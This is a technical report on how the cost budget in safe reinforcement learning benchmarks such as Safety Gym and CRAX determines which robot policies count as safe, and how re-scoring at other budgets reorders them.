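# How the choice of cost budget changes which robot policies count as safe

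## What a cost budget is and how it produces a verdict

A cost budget is the amount of unsafe behaviour that a benchmark for safe robot learning allows in one episode, which is one attempt at a task from the start to the time limit. These benchmarks belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that turns the robot's observations into actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges a policy by its return, the total reward it collects in an episode. Safe reinforcement learning also keeps a separate tally of cost, and every unsafe event adds to it. Researchers choose the budget and call a policy safe if its episode cost, averaged over many episodes, does not exceed it. Papers write the budget as *d* and also call it the cost limit or the cost threshold.

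### One episode in Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments in which a robot has to complete a task in a cluttered space. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes three robots. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Combining the three robots with three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) and two densities of clutter gives eighteen environments with safety costs. Nine more have no clutter, so that researchers can check whether an algorithm can do the task at all.

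In the PointGoal1 environment, the Point robot has to reach a goal position, and when it arrives a new goal appears somewhere else. It earns reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving. The floor has hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and at each step the simulator records a cost of 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 if it is not. If the robot spends 12 steps in one circle and 3 in another, its episode cost is 15. Each episode has a new random layout, so the next might cost 40 and the one after that 0. The evaluator averages the cost over many episodes and compares the average with the budget *d*, which Ray and colleagues set to 25 in all their experiments. A policy can therefore spend 2.5% of its time in hazards on average and still pass.

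The tally counts the time steps in which a violation occurs. One stay of 25 steps inside a hazard adds 25 to the total, as do 25 separate grazes of one step each, though a safety engineer might judge the two differently. The documentation of ALF, a third-party package that loads Safety Gym environments, confirms that the total for a step is 1 if any component of the cost is positive, however many violations occur at once. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a different rule for the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite used in much current work. There, the cost of a step is the sum of the separate violation signals, so a robot that commits two kinds of violation in one step incurs a cost of 2. The two rules give the same total when a task penalises only one kind of violation. When a task penalises several, a budget of 25 is slightly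 tighter in Safety-Gymnasium than in Safety Gym.

### The constrained decision process

The formal version of all this is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. A plain Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained kind adds a cost for each step and a budget. The problem is then to find the policy π that solves

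$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. In words: collect as much return as possible, provided that the expected episode cost is at most *d*.

The PointGoal1 environment defines the rewards, the costs and the physics, but it does not specify how much cost a safe policy may incur. Ray and colleagues call this budget "a human-selected hyperparameter", and their software reports costs without a threshold because, in their view, the system's human designer should choose it.

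The 𝔼 in the constraint means that the budget *d* limits the average cost, so individual episodes can exceed it. The usual verdict, the mean-cost rule, also uses the average, and a policy is safe if its average episode cost is within the budget. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, so it passes with a budget of 25, even though one episode in ten costs four times the budget. Other verdicts use the share of episodes that exceed the budget, but the mean-cost rule remains in common use. In November 2026, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still applied it in its normalised form, in which each episode's cost is divided by the budget and the policy is safe if the average over the evaluation episodes is at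 most 1. The paper describes its results as empirical safety under that protocol, which is a weaker claim than keeping every state safe.

Researchers also differ on when the constraint has to hold, even when they write it with the same formula. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a similar suite built on a different physics engine, checks only the finished policy, since a robot can crash any number of times in simulation before anyone copies its policy to real hardware. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want algorithms that can learn on the real machine, so they require every policy the algorithm tries during training to have an expected cost of at most *d*, which makes "within budget" a much stronger claim than in Gronauer's paper.

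Many of the algorithms that researchers test on these benchmarks handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which acts as a price on each point of cost. Training maximises the return minus λ times the overspend,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - d\Big),$$

and the algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the budget and lowers it while the cost is below. OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision: the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

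The alternative is to fix the penalty in advance and let the robot maximise its reward minus the penalties. Ray and colleagues object that no designer can tell beforehand which penalty will produce which level of safety. If it is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the robot may learn nothing. An adjustable multiplier lets the designer set a limit on cost instead of the size of the penalty. However, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that updating the multiplier automatically does not guarantee that the robot will stay within the budget in practice. The budget is therefore both the target during training and the pass mark afterwards.

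### From a verdict to a ranking

Benchmarks compare algorithms, so they need a ranking as well as a verdict on each policy. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. Between two agents that meet it after equal amounts of training, one dominates if it is better on either return or training cost rate and at least as good on the other. Training cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training, so it includes unsafe events from when the robot was still learning. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, a run that stayed within budget on average throughout training has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

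This is only a partial order. It gives no way to compare two policies that both overspend, and it can leave two safe ones unranked. For example, the paper tests two standard algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), each with a Lagrange multiplier attached. When results are averaged over all eighteen environments and scaled so that PPO without any constraint scores 1, TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return (0.331 against 0.24), but PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate (0.245 against 0.265), so neither dominates. On the smaller set of six environments that the paper recommends to researchers with less computing power, TRPO-Lagrangian has both the higher return and the lower cost rate, though the cost rates are nearly equal, at 0.322 and 0.323.

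Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which computes its penalty from scratch at every update, had a scaled return of 0.784 over the eighteen environments, more than double that of either Lagrangian method. But it also exceeded its cost budget by far more. Its average violation was 0.593, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, compared with 0.018 and 0.026 for the Lagrangian methods. Under the first part of the rule, CPO therefore ranks last among the constrained algorithms, regardless of its return.

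The violation score is the amount by which average cost exceeds the budget, or zero if the cost is under the budget. An algorithm that exceeds the budget in one environment therefore cannot make up for it by staying under in another. An algorithm whose cost fluctuates evenly around *d* will also show a small positive violation on average, because only the fluctuations above *d* count. This is presumably part of why the paper's criterion is an average violation of zero "or within noise of zero" rather than exactly zero.

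Gronauer adopts a simpler version of the ranking that ignores training cost. A policy within budget ranks above one outside it, and between two policies within budget, the one with the higher return ranks higher. He also uses the budget to help choose which version of each algorithm appears in the results. For each algorithm, he tried a grid of settings and reported the one with the highest return among those that met the constraint, or the one with the smallest violation if none did.

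### Why there is a threshold in the first place

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The budget represents that point. They give this as their reason for preferring constrained reinforcement learning to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which looks for good trade-offs among several goals, such as high return and low cost, and, they say, has no standard equivalent of the threshold.

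*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a non-standard multi-objective method with something very like a saturation point. The method ranks the objectives by priority and caps an action's value on each objective at a threshold τ, replacing the value *Q* with min(τ, *Q*). Two actions that both reach the threshold on the first objective count as equally good on it, so the next objective decides between them. The cap applies to the value of an action in a given state, whereas a cost budget applies to the average cost of an episode, but in both cases improvement beyond the limit doesn't count.

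I̶f the argument has a weak point it is the step from "there is a saturation point" to "the saturation point is *d*".

The first is a claim about safety in general, and it is plausible for many machines. The second needs evidence about a particular machine, and a hyperparameter that a researcher sets by hand is not such evidence. Spoor and colleagues, who repeat the saturation argument, also observe that people often set the cost limit to an arbitrary value. An arbitrary limit could match the saturation point only by luck.

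Some researchers set the budget to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on learning with hard constraints, sets the cost tolerance of all its baseline algorithms to 0 to aim for almost-sure safety. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the episode cost is zero with probability one. This makes *d* = 0 the only budget at which a limit on the average is also a limit on practically every episode.

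Ray and colleagues do not apply saturation consistently either. Their violation score treats all cost below the budget as harmless, as saturation requires, but their training cost rate still counts that cost. They defend this by saying that a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened and that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. The two measures may be compatible if the budget describes what is acceptable in a finished policy and the cost rate describes harm already done in training. Still, if equal sums of cost carry equal risk, it is hard to see why, under a budget of 25, the 25th point of cost should matter less than the 26th.

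Achiam (2021), one of the three authors, later wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that Safety Gym is useful for testing whether a learning procedure is well designed but "not useful for evaluating the safety of a system aimed at deployment". Its hazards only crudely represent real ones. He contrasts AI safety research with fields such as nuclear and aerospace engineering, where risk combines the severity and frequency of incidents, and a safety requirement is a condition that must hold before engineers consider the risk under control. A cost of 0 or 1 per step records how often incidents happen but not how severe they are. The budget has the form of a safety requirement but lacks the hazard analysis that would normally justify the number.

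### Three questions and one number

A single budget is used to judge whether a policy is safe, which of two policies is safer, and which safe policy is best. These judgments are easy to confuse, but they depend on the budget in different ways. Results from Tetteh and Fleming on PointGoal1 help distinguish them. They tested five algorithms with a budget of 25, running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging over three or four training runs per algorithm. Besides CPO and the two Lagrangian methods above, they tested SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, and FOCOPS, which also constrains expected cost.

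| Algorithm | Return | Mean episode cost | Cost divided by budget | Within budget of 25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 0.76 | Yes |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 1.88 | No |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 1.92 | No |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 2.08 | No |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 2.20 | No |

Whether a policy counts as safe depends on the budget. Here CPO passes and the rest fail. Ray and colleagues found roughly the reverse across their eighteen environments, where CPO was the one that exceeded the budget. A verdict applies to particular trained policies on a particular task, so the algorithm used is a poor guide to whether a policy will pass.

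Ranking policies by their average safety doesn't require a budget. The mean costs range from 19 to 55, and dividing them all by a budget of 25 leaves their order unchanged. The ranking does assume that lower cost is always safer. According to the saturation argument, that assumption is false for policies below the threshold, so policies with mean costs of 5 and 20 are equally safe under a budget of 25.

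Choosing the best safe policy depends on both cost and return. The budget determines which policies qualify, and the best is the one with the highest return among them. In this table, CPO is best because it is the only policy that qualifies. Its return of 2.9 is about a ninth of TRPO-Lagrangian's, and other policies collect more than 25 on the same task. Such a low return suggests that the robot reaches few goals, and one way to avoid hazards is to move very little.

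## How moving the budget reorders policies that are already trained

On PointGoal1, CPO came first at a budget of 25 because nothing else passed. Now keep the same five algorithms, with the same returns and the same costs, and raise the budget to 47. TRPO-Lagrangian passes too, and its return of 25.7 easily beats CPO's 2.9. Nobody has trained anything or run another episode. This is re-scoring, which means judging finished policies against a different budget. Anyone with a table of returns and costs can do it, and a little arithmetic settles in advance which changes are possible. (Results tables usually average several training runs, so the arithmetic treats each algorithm's average as if it described a single policy.)

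### What a larger budget can and cannot change

Write $C_i$ for the mean episode cost of policy *i* and $R_i$ for its return. The policies that pass at budget *d* are

$$S(d) = \{\, i : C_i \le d \,\}.$$

If *d* is smaller than *d′*, every policy with a cost of at most *d* also has a cost of at most *d′*, so the passing set *S(d)* lies inside *S(d′)*. Raising the budget can add policies to this set but can't remove any. If a paper reports that a policy passes at 25 and fails at 40, then either the paper contains a mistake or the two results come from different policies, each trained for its own budget.

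The order by mean cost stays the same at every budget. What can change is the ranking among passing policies. Suppose policy *j* has both a higher return and a higher cost than policy *i*. Below $C_i$ both fail. From $C_i$ up to $C_j$ only *i* passes, so it ranks higher. From $C_j$ upward both pass, and *j* ranks higher because of its return:

$$i \succ j \ \text{ for } \ C_i \le d < C_j, \qquad\quad j \succ i \ \text{ for } \ d \ge C_j.$$

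A rank reversal is a change in which of two policies ranks higher when only the budget changes. It happens only once, where the budget equals the higher of the two policies' costs. For CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, that budget is 47.

If policy *i* has both a higher return and a lower cost than policy *j*, changing the budget can't reverse their order, because *i* meets every budget that *j* meets and has the higher return. TRPO-Lagrangian (return 25.7, cost 47) has this advantage over SAC-Lagrangian (return 25.4, cost 48), though the differences are small enough that another round of training might swap the two.

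When both policies exceed the budget, Ray and colleagues don't rank them. Gronauer breaks ties between settings by choosing the one with the smallest violation. Applied to policies, that rule would rank *i* above *j* here too, because $C_i - d$ is smaller than $C_j - d$. The ranking would still reverse at a budget of $C_j$.

### Which policies can ever come first

By the same reasoning, the policies that could win at some budget are those on the return-cost frontier of the compared set. Ignoring exact ties, these are the policies that no other policy in the set matches or beats on both return and cost. A policy off the frontier never wins, because some other policy has at least its return at no more than its cost, and so passes whenever it does. A frontier policy wins when the budget equals its own cost, because any other policy that passes has an equal or lower cost and, by the definition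 of the frontier, must have a lower return. It keeps winning until the budget reaches the cost of the next frontier policy.

On PointGoal1, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are the only two of the five algorithms on the frontier. CPO wins at budgets from 19 up to 47, and TRPO-Lagrangian wins from 47 on. SAC-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian cannot win at any budget.

A cost budget acts as a ceiling like those in the ε-constraint method, which optimises one objective and puts a ceiling ε on each of the others. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) traces the method to work from 1971. Solving the problem repeatedly with different ceilings produces the whole Pareto front, the set of options where improving one objective means worsening another. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) uses constraints to search for good trade-offs between several objectives. It sets up a constrained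 decision process whose limits keep the search inside a target region, with a reward designed so that the solution is Pareto optimal.

Re-scoring is more limited than either, because it only selects among policies that are already trained. The frontier it finds depends on which policies are compared, so adding one good algorithm can remove a former winner from the frontier at every budget.

*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) compares algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and marks the highest return among those whose average cost is below 25. On a Point robot's goal task, C-TRPO has a return of 19.3 and a cost of 23.3, CPO has 20.4 and 28.2, and C3PO, the algorithm that the paper introduces, has 23.8 and 37.9. Among these three, a higher return comes with a higher cost, so raising the budget changes which one ranks first. Only C-TRPO passes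 at 25. CPO would have the highest return among those that pass if the budget were raised above 28.2, and C3PO would if it were raised above 37.9.

The budget also affects how large an improvement looks. *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025) reports average returns 10.3% to 50.2% higher than those of the best baseline that stayed within the cost limit, so the percentage depends on where that limit is set. With the policies fixed, a looser budget can only add baselines to the comparison. The best qualifying baseline therefore stays the same or improves, and the new algorithm's lead stays the same or shrinks. A tighter budget can widen the lead, as long as the new algorithm still stays within the limit.

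### Re-scoring CRAX

CRAX, a benchmark from June 2026, has a larger set of results. It runs on MuJoCo XLA, a version of the MuJoCo physics engine that can use graphics processors, and its designers report training up to 200 times faster than on comparable CPU-based benchmarks. That speed let them train each algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds (independent training runs) on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty.

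In three of the tasks, a mobile robot in an arena has to reach goals, push a block or circle a fixed point. In four others, a walking robot must move forward while respecting a limit on its speed, height, where it steps or which feet touch the floor. In the last, a two-link arm reaches for a target while avoiding flat hazards. Cost is not always a count of unsafe time steps. In Point Goal, for instance, it grows as the robot nears the centre of a hazard, so a cost of 25 there is not the same amount of unsafe behaviour as a cost of 25 in Safety Gym.

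The designers compared ordinary PPO with seven safe algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are familiar from PointGoal1. PPOCost subtracts one point of reward for each point of cost. PPOPID replaces the usual update of the Lagrange multiplier with a controller that damps its swings. PPOSauté lets the policy observe how much of its budget remains. P3O adds a penalty when the cost goes over budget, and CRPO alternates between raising the reward and lowering the cost. An algorithm wins a task if it has the highest return among those with a mean cost below 25.

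CRAX counts wins only at that budget. The winners given here for other budgets are this report's own calculations from CRAX's published averages, which are rounded to one decimal place. The winners on the easiest level of Point Goal are as follows.

| Algorithm | Return | Mean episode cost | Budgets at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 10.2 | 10.2 up to 24.8 |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | 24.8 up to 24.9 |
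| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 24.9 up to 25.1 |
| PPOPID | 34.0 | 24.9 | None |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 25.1 and above |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | None |
| PPOSauté | 33.9 | 94.0 | None |
| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | None |

PPO-Lagrangian is the official winner, but it ranks first only within a range of budgets 0.2 cost points wide. Differences that small may well be random error. The wider pattern is more reliable. PPOCost wins across a range of more than 14 points, and FOCOPS wins at every budget from 25.1 up. FOCOPS stays first even with no limit on cost, because its return is slightly higher than that of PPO, which ignores cost and incurs four times as much. Of the 28 pairs of algorithms on this task, 20 change places at some budget.

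The narrow window also shows how a budget differs from a fixed penalty. Suppose an evaluator scored each policy as its return minus *w* times its cost. To beat FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian would need *w* to be above 14.5, because its return is 2.9 points lower and its cost is only 0.2 points lower. To beat PPOCost, it would need *w* to be below about 0.49. No single *w* does both, so PPO-Lagrangian can't rank first under any fixed penalty, though it does under a budget of 25. Weighted sums are known to miss policies on the parts of a frontier that curve inward, which the ε-constraint method can find by capping cost instead. It is debatable whether such a policy should rank first, since choosing PPO-Lagrangian here gives up nearly 8% of FOCOPS's return for a cost difference of less than 1%.

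The ranking also reverses, with wider margins, in Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. On the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 2,442.8 at a cost of 12.0, and CRPO has a return of 2,824.4 at a cost of 29.0. PPO-Lagrangian ranks first at budgets from 12 up to 29, and CRPO ranks first at 30, with a return about 16% higher. Plain PPO has nearly twice CRPO's return, but its cost of 1,153 is about 46 times the official budget.

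Across all eight tasks at the easiest level, the winners at three budgets are:

| Task | Budget 14 | Budget 25 | Budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | PPOCost | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
| Point Push | No policy passes | FOCOPS | FOCOPS |
| Point Circle | PPOCost | CRPO | CRPO |
| Reacher Reach | PPOSauté | PPOSauté | PPOSauté |
| Walker Pathway | PPOCost | P3O | P3O |
| Spider Lift | P3O | P3O | P3O |
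| Humanoid Velocity | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CRPO |
| Humanoid Height | PPOPID | PPO | PPO |

At a budget of 25, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O tie for the most wins, with two each, and PPOCost has none. Raising the budget to 30 changes only two of the eight winners, but PPO-Lagrangian loses both of its wins. FOCOPS, P3O and CRPO then have two each. At a budget of 14, PPOCost leads with three wins.

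PPO-Lagrangian also shows that a ranking can change even when the passing sets are nested. It passes on three tasks at a budget of 14, seven at 25 and all eight at 30, and raising the budget can never make it fail a task it already passed. But it wins one task at 14, two at 25 and none at 30. Its own results stay the same, but at the looser budget competitors with higher returns also pass.

On some tasks, changing the budget hardly affects the ranking. On Reacher Reach, PPOSauté has a higher return and a lower cost than each of the other six safe algorithms, so it ranks first at every budget from 6.2 until plain PPO comes within budget at 84.8. On Walker Pathway and Humanoid Height, even plain PPO, which is trained for reward alone, stays within 25 at this level, so the budget is not binding. All eight algorithms pass on both tasks at 25, so raising the budget further cannot change the ranking.

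The harder levels add sixteen contests, making 24 combinations of task and level. At the official budget, P3O wins eight, FOCOPS six and CRPO three. The designers describe P3O and FOCOPS as the strongest baselines. At a budget of 31, CRPO leads with seven wins, and P3O and FOCOPS have six each. (A budget of 30 would leave one contest undecided, because CRPO's cost on the middle level of Humanoid Velocity rounds to exactly 30.0.) Only six of the 24 winners change. Four of those changes involve FOCOPS, which gains two contests and loses two, so its total stays the same. CRPO gains four and loses none, which moves it from third place to first.

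A lead of one contest is small, and some wins mean little. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O wins with a return of 0.1 because the other passing algorithms have returns of about zero. Plain PPO, which does not pass, has a return of 15.6. Still, the best algorithm on CRAX changes when the budget moves from 25 to 31.

### The 2019 comparison of CPO with Lagrangian methods

CPO ranked last among the constrained algorithms in the original Safety Gym results, which is the best-known result that a looser budget might have changed. Its scaled return over the eighteen environments was more than three times PPO-Lagrangian's, but its violation was 0.593 against 0.026. A looser budget can reverse the ranking of two policies when one has both higher return and higher cost. Ray and colleagues concluded that CPO "performs poorly on Safety Gym environments by comparison to Lagrangian methods", and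 their ranking rule supports that at a budget of 25.

To find where a reversal would occur, one has to turn the violation back into a cost. For an overspending policy in a single environment, the score is the overspend divided by PPO's overspend,

$$\text{violation} = \frac{C - d}{C_{\text{PPO}} - d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = d + \text{violation} \times (C_{\text{PPO}} - d).$$

A violation of 0.593 thus means that the policy's cost was about 59% of the way from 25 to PPO's cost. PPO's cost varies widely between environments, so no single looser budget corresponds to the average violation. In later results from OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, PPO's mean cost was 55.7 on PointGoal1 and 374.0 on CarButton1, where a car has to press buttons and avoid moving obstacles. With those values, a violation of 0.593 would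 mean a cost of about 43 on PointGoal1 and 232 on CarButton1.

CPO's average violation of 0.593 is even less informative when broken down by robot. The violation was 0.353 on the Point environments, 0.361 on the Car environments and 1.065 on those with Doggo, the four-legged robot. With Point, CPO matched unconstrained PPO's return (1.005 against 1) while exceeding the budget by about a third as much, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.348. A moderately looser budget could plausibly have put CPO ahead in several of those environments. With Doggo, CPO exceeded the budget by even more than PPO, which ignores cost, so a budget loose enough for CPO would often have constrained nothing. PPO-Lagrangian, the safe alternative, also did poorly with Doggo, where its return was 0.0.

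Even the individual environments differ in kind, because a reversal needs one policy to be higher on both return and cost, and averages can show that relation when many of the environments behind them don't. OmniSafe trained newer implementations of both algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium with a budget of 25. Its eight navigation tasks divide like this:

| Task | CPO: return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return / cost | Higher-ranked when at least one passes |
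|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 13.0 / 25.8 | CPO from a budget of 28.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 13.3 / 21.7 | CPO from 43.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 3.6 / 32.7 | 1.6 / 13.8 | CPO from 32.7 |
| PointButton2 | 5.1 / 48.9 | 0.9 / 33.7 | CPO from 48.9 |
| PointGoal2 | 2.5 / 40.8 | 2.0 / 41.2 | CPO at every budget |
| CarButton1 | 0.8 / 37.9 | 0.3 / 55.5 | CPO at every budget |
| PointButton1 | 4.0 / 40.0 | 4.6 / 20.8 | PPO-Lagrangian at every budget |
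| CarButton2 | 0.2 / 48.6 | 0.8 / 47.9 | PPO-Lagrangian at every budget |

The order of the two algorithms reverses on half of the tasks, at budgets from 28.8 to 48.9. On the other half, the budget doesn't change the order, and each algorithm ranks first on half of those tasks. The spreads are large (PPO-Lagrangian's cost on PointGoal1 is 25.8 plus or minus 35), so the close rows are weak evidence. These policies are also different from the 2019 ones, so they can't be used to infer what the 2019 policies would have done. They do show that a comparison of the same two algorithms can include both kinds of task, which an average over all the tasks would not distinguish.

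The 2019 ranking rule also compares passing agents on their cost rate during training. CPO's scaled cost rate was 0.646 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.245, and changing *d* after training would not alter either number. If a looser budget had let CPO pass, it would have had the better return but the worse cost rate, so the rule would have left the two unranked. Gronauer's simpler rule, which ignores cost during training, would then have ranked CPO above PPO-Lagrangian.

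### The objection that these policies aimed for 25

Re-scoring trained policies at a looser budget can look unfair because it favors algorithms that exceeded the original budget. On Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian was trained with a budget of 25 and settled at a cost of 24.9. With a budget of 30, it would probably have settled close to 30 and collected more return. Re-scoring at 30 still uses the policy it learned for 25, and compares that policy with one from CRPO that exceeded the budget of 25 by 4 points on Humanoid Velocity.

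The objection is right about algorithms. A win at 30 in the re-scored table does not show that CRPO would beat PPO-Lagrangian if both had trained for a budget of 30, and only retraining can settle that. The objection also explains a gap in the Point Goal results, where five of the eight algorithms have costs between 24.8 and 25.2 and none has a cost between 10.2 and 24.8. Nobody trained a policy for a budget of 15 or 20, so PPOCost wins at every budget in that gap with a return of only 27.1. A PPO-Lagrangian policy trained for 20 might well beat it.

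The objection is weaker for algorithms that never use the budget. Plain PPO ignores cost, and PPOCost subtracts a fixed penalty, so both would have learned the same policies under any budget. Re-scoring these two gives the same result as retraining them, although retraining would still change the policies they are compared with.

Some newer policies avoid part of the problem by taking the desired cost as an input. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two of them, CDT and RCDT, at several thresholds without retraining. For six other methods whose training depends on the threshold, the paper trains a separate model for each threshold. The costs of CDT and RCDT still have to be measured again at each threshold, because their behaviour changes with the desired cost, so this isn't quite re-scoring.

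Re-scoring can show which finished policy to choose at a given budget. An operator choosing among the eight Point Goal policies who can tolerate a mean cost of 30 should take FOCOPS over PPO-Lagrangian, regardless of the budget each was trained to meet. Re-scoring also clarifies the published ranking, where a win depends on both return and whether the policy stays within the budget of 25. FOCOPS had the highest return of any algorithm in the Point Goal table but lost because its cost exceeded the budget by 0.1.

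## Verdicts decided by a fraction of a cost point

Near misses like that of FOCOPS are normal for algorithms of this kind, because their average cost tends to hover around the budget. If taking more risk brings more return, the best policy within a budget uses all of it. A Lagrange multiplier pushes training towards that point because, unless it drops to zero, it settles only when the average cost equals *d*. CRPO does the same without a multiplier by switching between raising reward and lowering cost whenever its estimated cost crosses the budget.

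### How closely costs crowd around the budget

The results in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) show how strong this effect can be. On the three Point tasks and Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO have 60 mean costs across the three levels of difficulty. Of these, 33 lie within one point of the budget of 25, and 20 of those pass while 13 fail. On the four walking tasks, none of the same algorithms' 60 costs comes that close. Even plain PPO stays under budget on some of these tasks, but on Humanoid Velocity the budget certainly constrains the policy. Perhaps a robot there gains too little from breaking the speed limit for a few steps to make the last points of the budget worth using.

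Mean costs cluster around the budget of 25 most clearly in CRAX's hyperparameter sweeps, where the designers changed one training setting at a time and trained three seeds for each value. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID and FOCOPS, the sweep of general settings (such as the learning rate) covers 62 configurations on the easiest levels of Point Goal and Point Push. The mean cost is within 1.5 points of 25 in 60 of them and within half a point in 53. By CRAX's rule, 36 clearly pass and 12 clearly fail. The other 14 have a printed cost of exactly 25.0.

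PPO-Lagrangian's return varied far more than its cost. PPO's clip setting limits how far one update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost went from 24.6 to 24.9. PPOSauté's cost was less steady, ranging from 0.2 to 99.8 on Point Goal depending on how the algorithm discounted its remaining budget.

Policy costs cluster near the budget, wherever it is set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian's mean costs were between 18.5 and 20.8 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 20. Costs also swing around the limit during training. In an OmniSafe case study, PPO-Lagrangian's costs swung widely, and adding a PID controller made the swings much smaller. When costs swing, the final verdict depends partly on when training stops.

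### The chance of a wrong verdict

As Vignola and colleagues point out, computing an expected cost exactly would take infinitely many episodes, so evaluators average a finite number. If a policy's true mean cost equals the budget *d* and the estimate is unbiased, the estimate lands on either side of *d* about equally often, so the policy passes about half the time. An algorithm that hit the budget exactly on all eight CRAX tasks would pass four of them on average, and all eight about once in 256 attempts.

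For a policy near the line but not on it, the chance of a wrong verdict depends on the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. Costs vary between episodes because the layouts differ, and between seeds because each training run produces a different policy. Write $\sigma_e$ for the standard deviation between episodes of one policy and $\sigma_s$ for the standard deviation between the true mean costs of different seeds. With *k* seeds and *n* episodes for each,

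$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}{k}}.$$

Suppose $\sigma_s$ is 4, $\sigma_e$ is 20, and an evaluator runs 100 episodes for each of 5 seeds. The standard error is then √((16 + 4)/5) = 2 cost points. With 20 seeds, it is 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the chances of a wrong verdict are as follows.

| Distance of the true mean from the budget | Wrong verdict with 5 seeds | Wrong verdict with 20 seeds |
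|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 31% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

At a distance of 0.1, the verdict is barely better than chance. An evaluator would need about 5,400 seeds to reduce the error rate there to 5%, compared with 54 at a distance of 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same quadratic rule for reinforcement learning on language models, where halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds needed.

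With five seeds, even an unlimited number of episodes would only reduce the standard error from 2 to 1.8, because the differences between training runs remain. For a single finished policy, only the variation between episodes matters, and running 10,000 of them brings the standard error down to 0.2. An operator can therefore check fairly easily in simulation whether a particular policy is within budget, but it takes many training runs to establish whether an algorithm usually produces policies that are.

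Published spreads can be much larger than in this example. In OmniSafe's results, PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 25.80 on PointGoal1, so it fails the budget of 25 by 0.8, but the standard deviation is 34.99. If that standard deviation is across ten independent evaluations, as in the library's table for unconstrained algorithms, the standard error is about 11. TRPO-Lagrangian passes with a cost of 22.98 and a standard deviation of 8.45. On the same assumption, an algorithm with a true mean of exactly 25 would score 22.98 or lower about 22% of the time.

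CRAX reports results for its standard configuration twice, with ten seeds in the main results and three in its second sweep, which varies safety-specific settings. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS on three tasks, the verdicts differ in 5 of 12 cases. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point Push was 25.2 with three seeds and 17.6 with ten. All five cases fail in the sweep and pass in the main results, so chance may not be the whole explanation. The sweep seems to use costs recorded during training, whereas the main results average 128 evaluation episodes.

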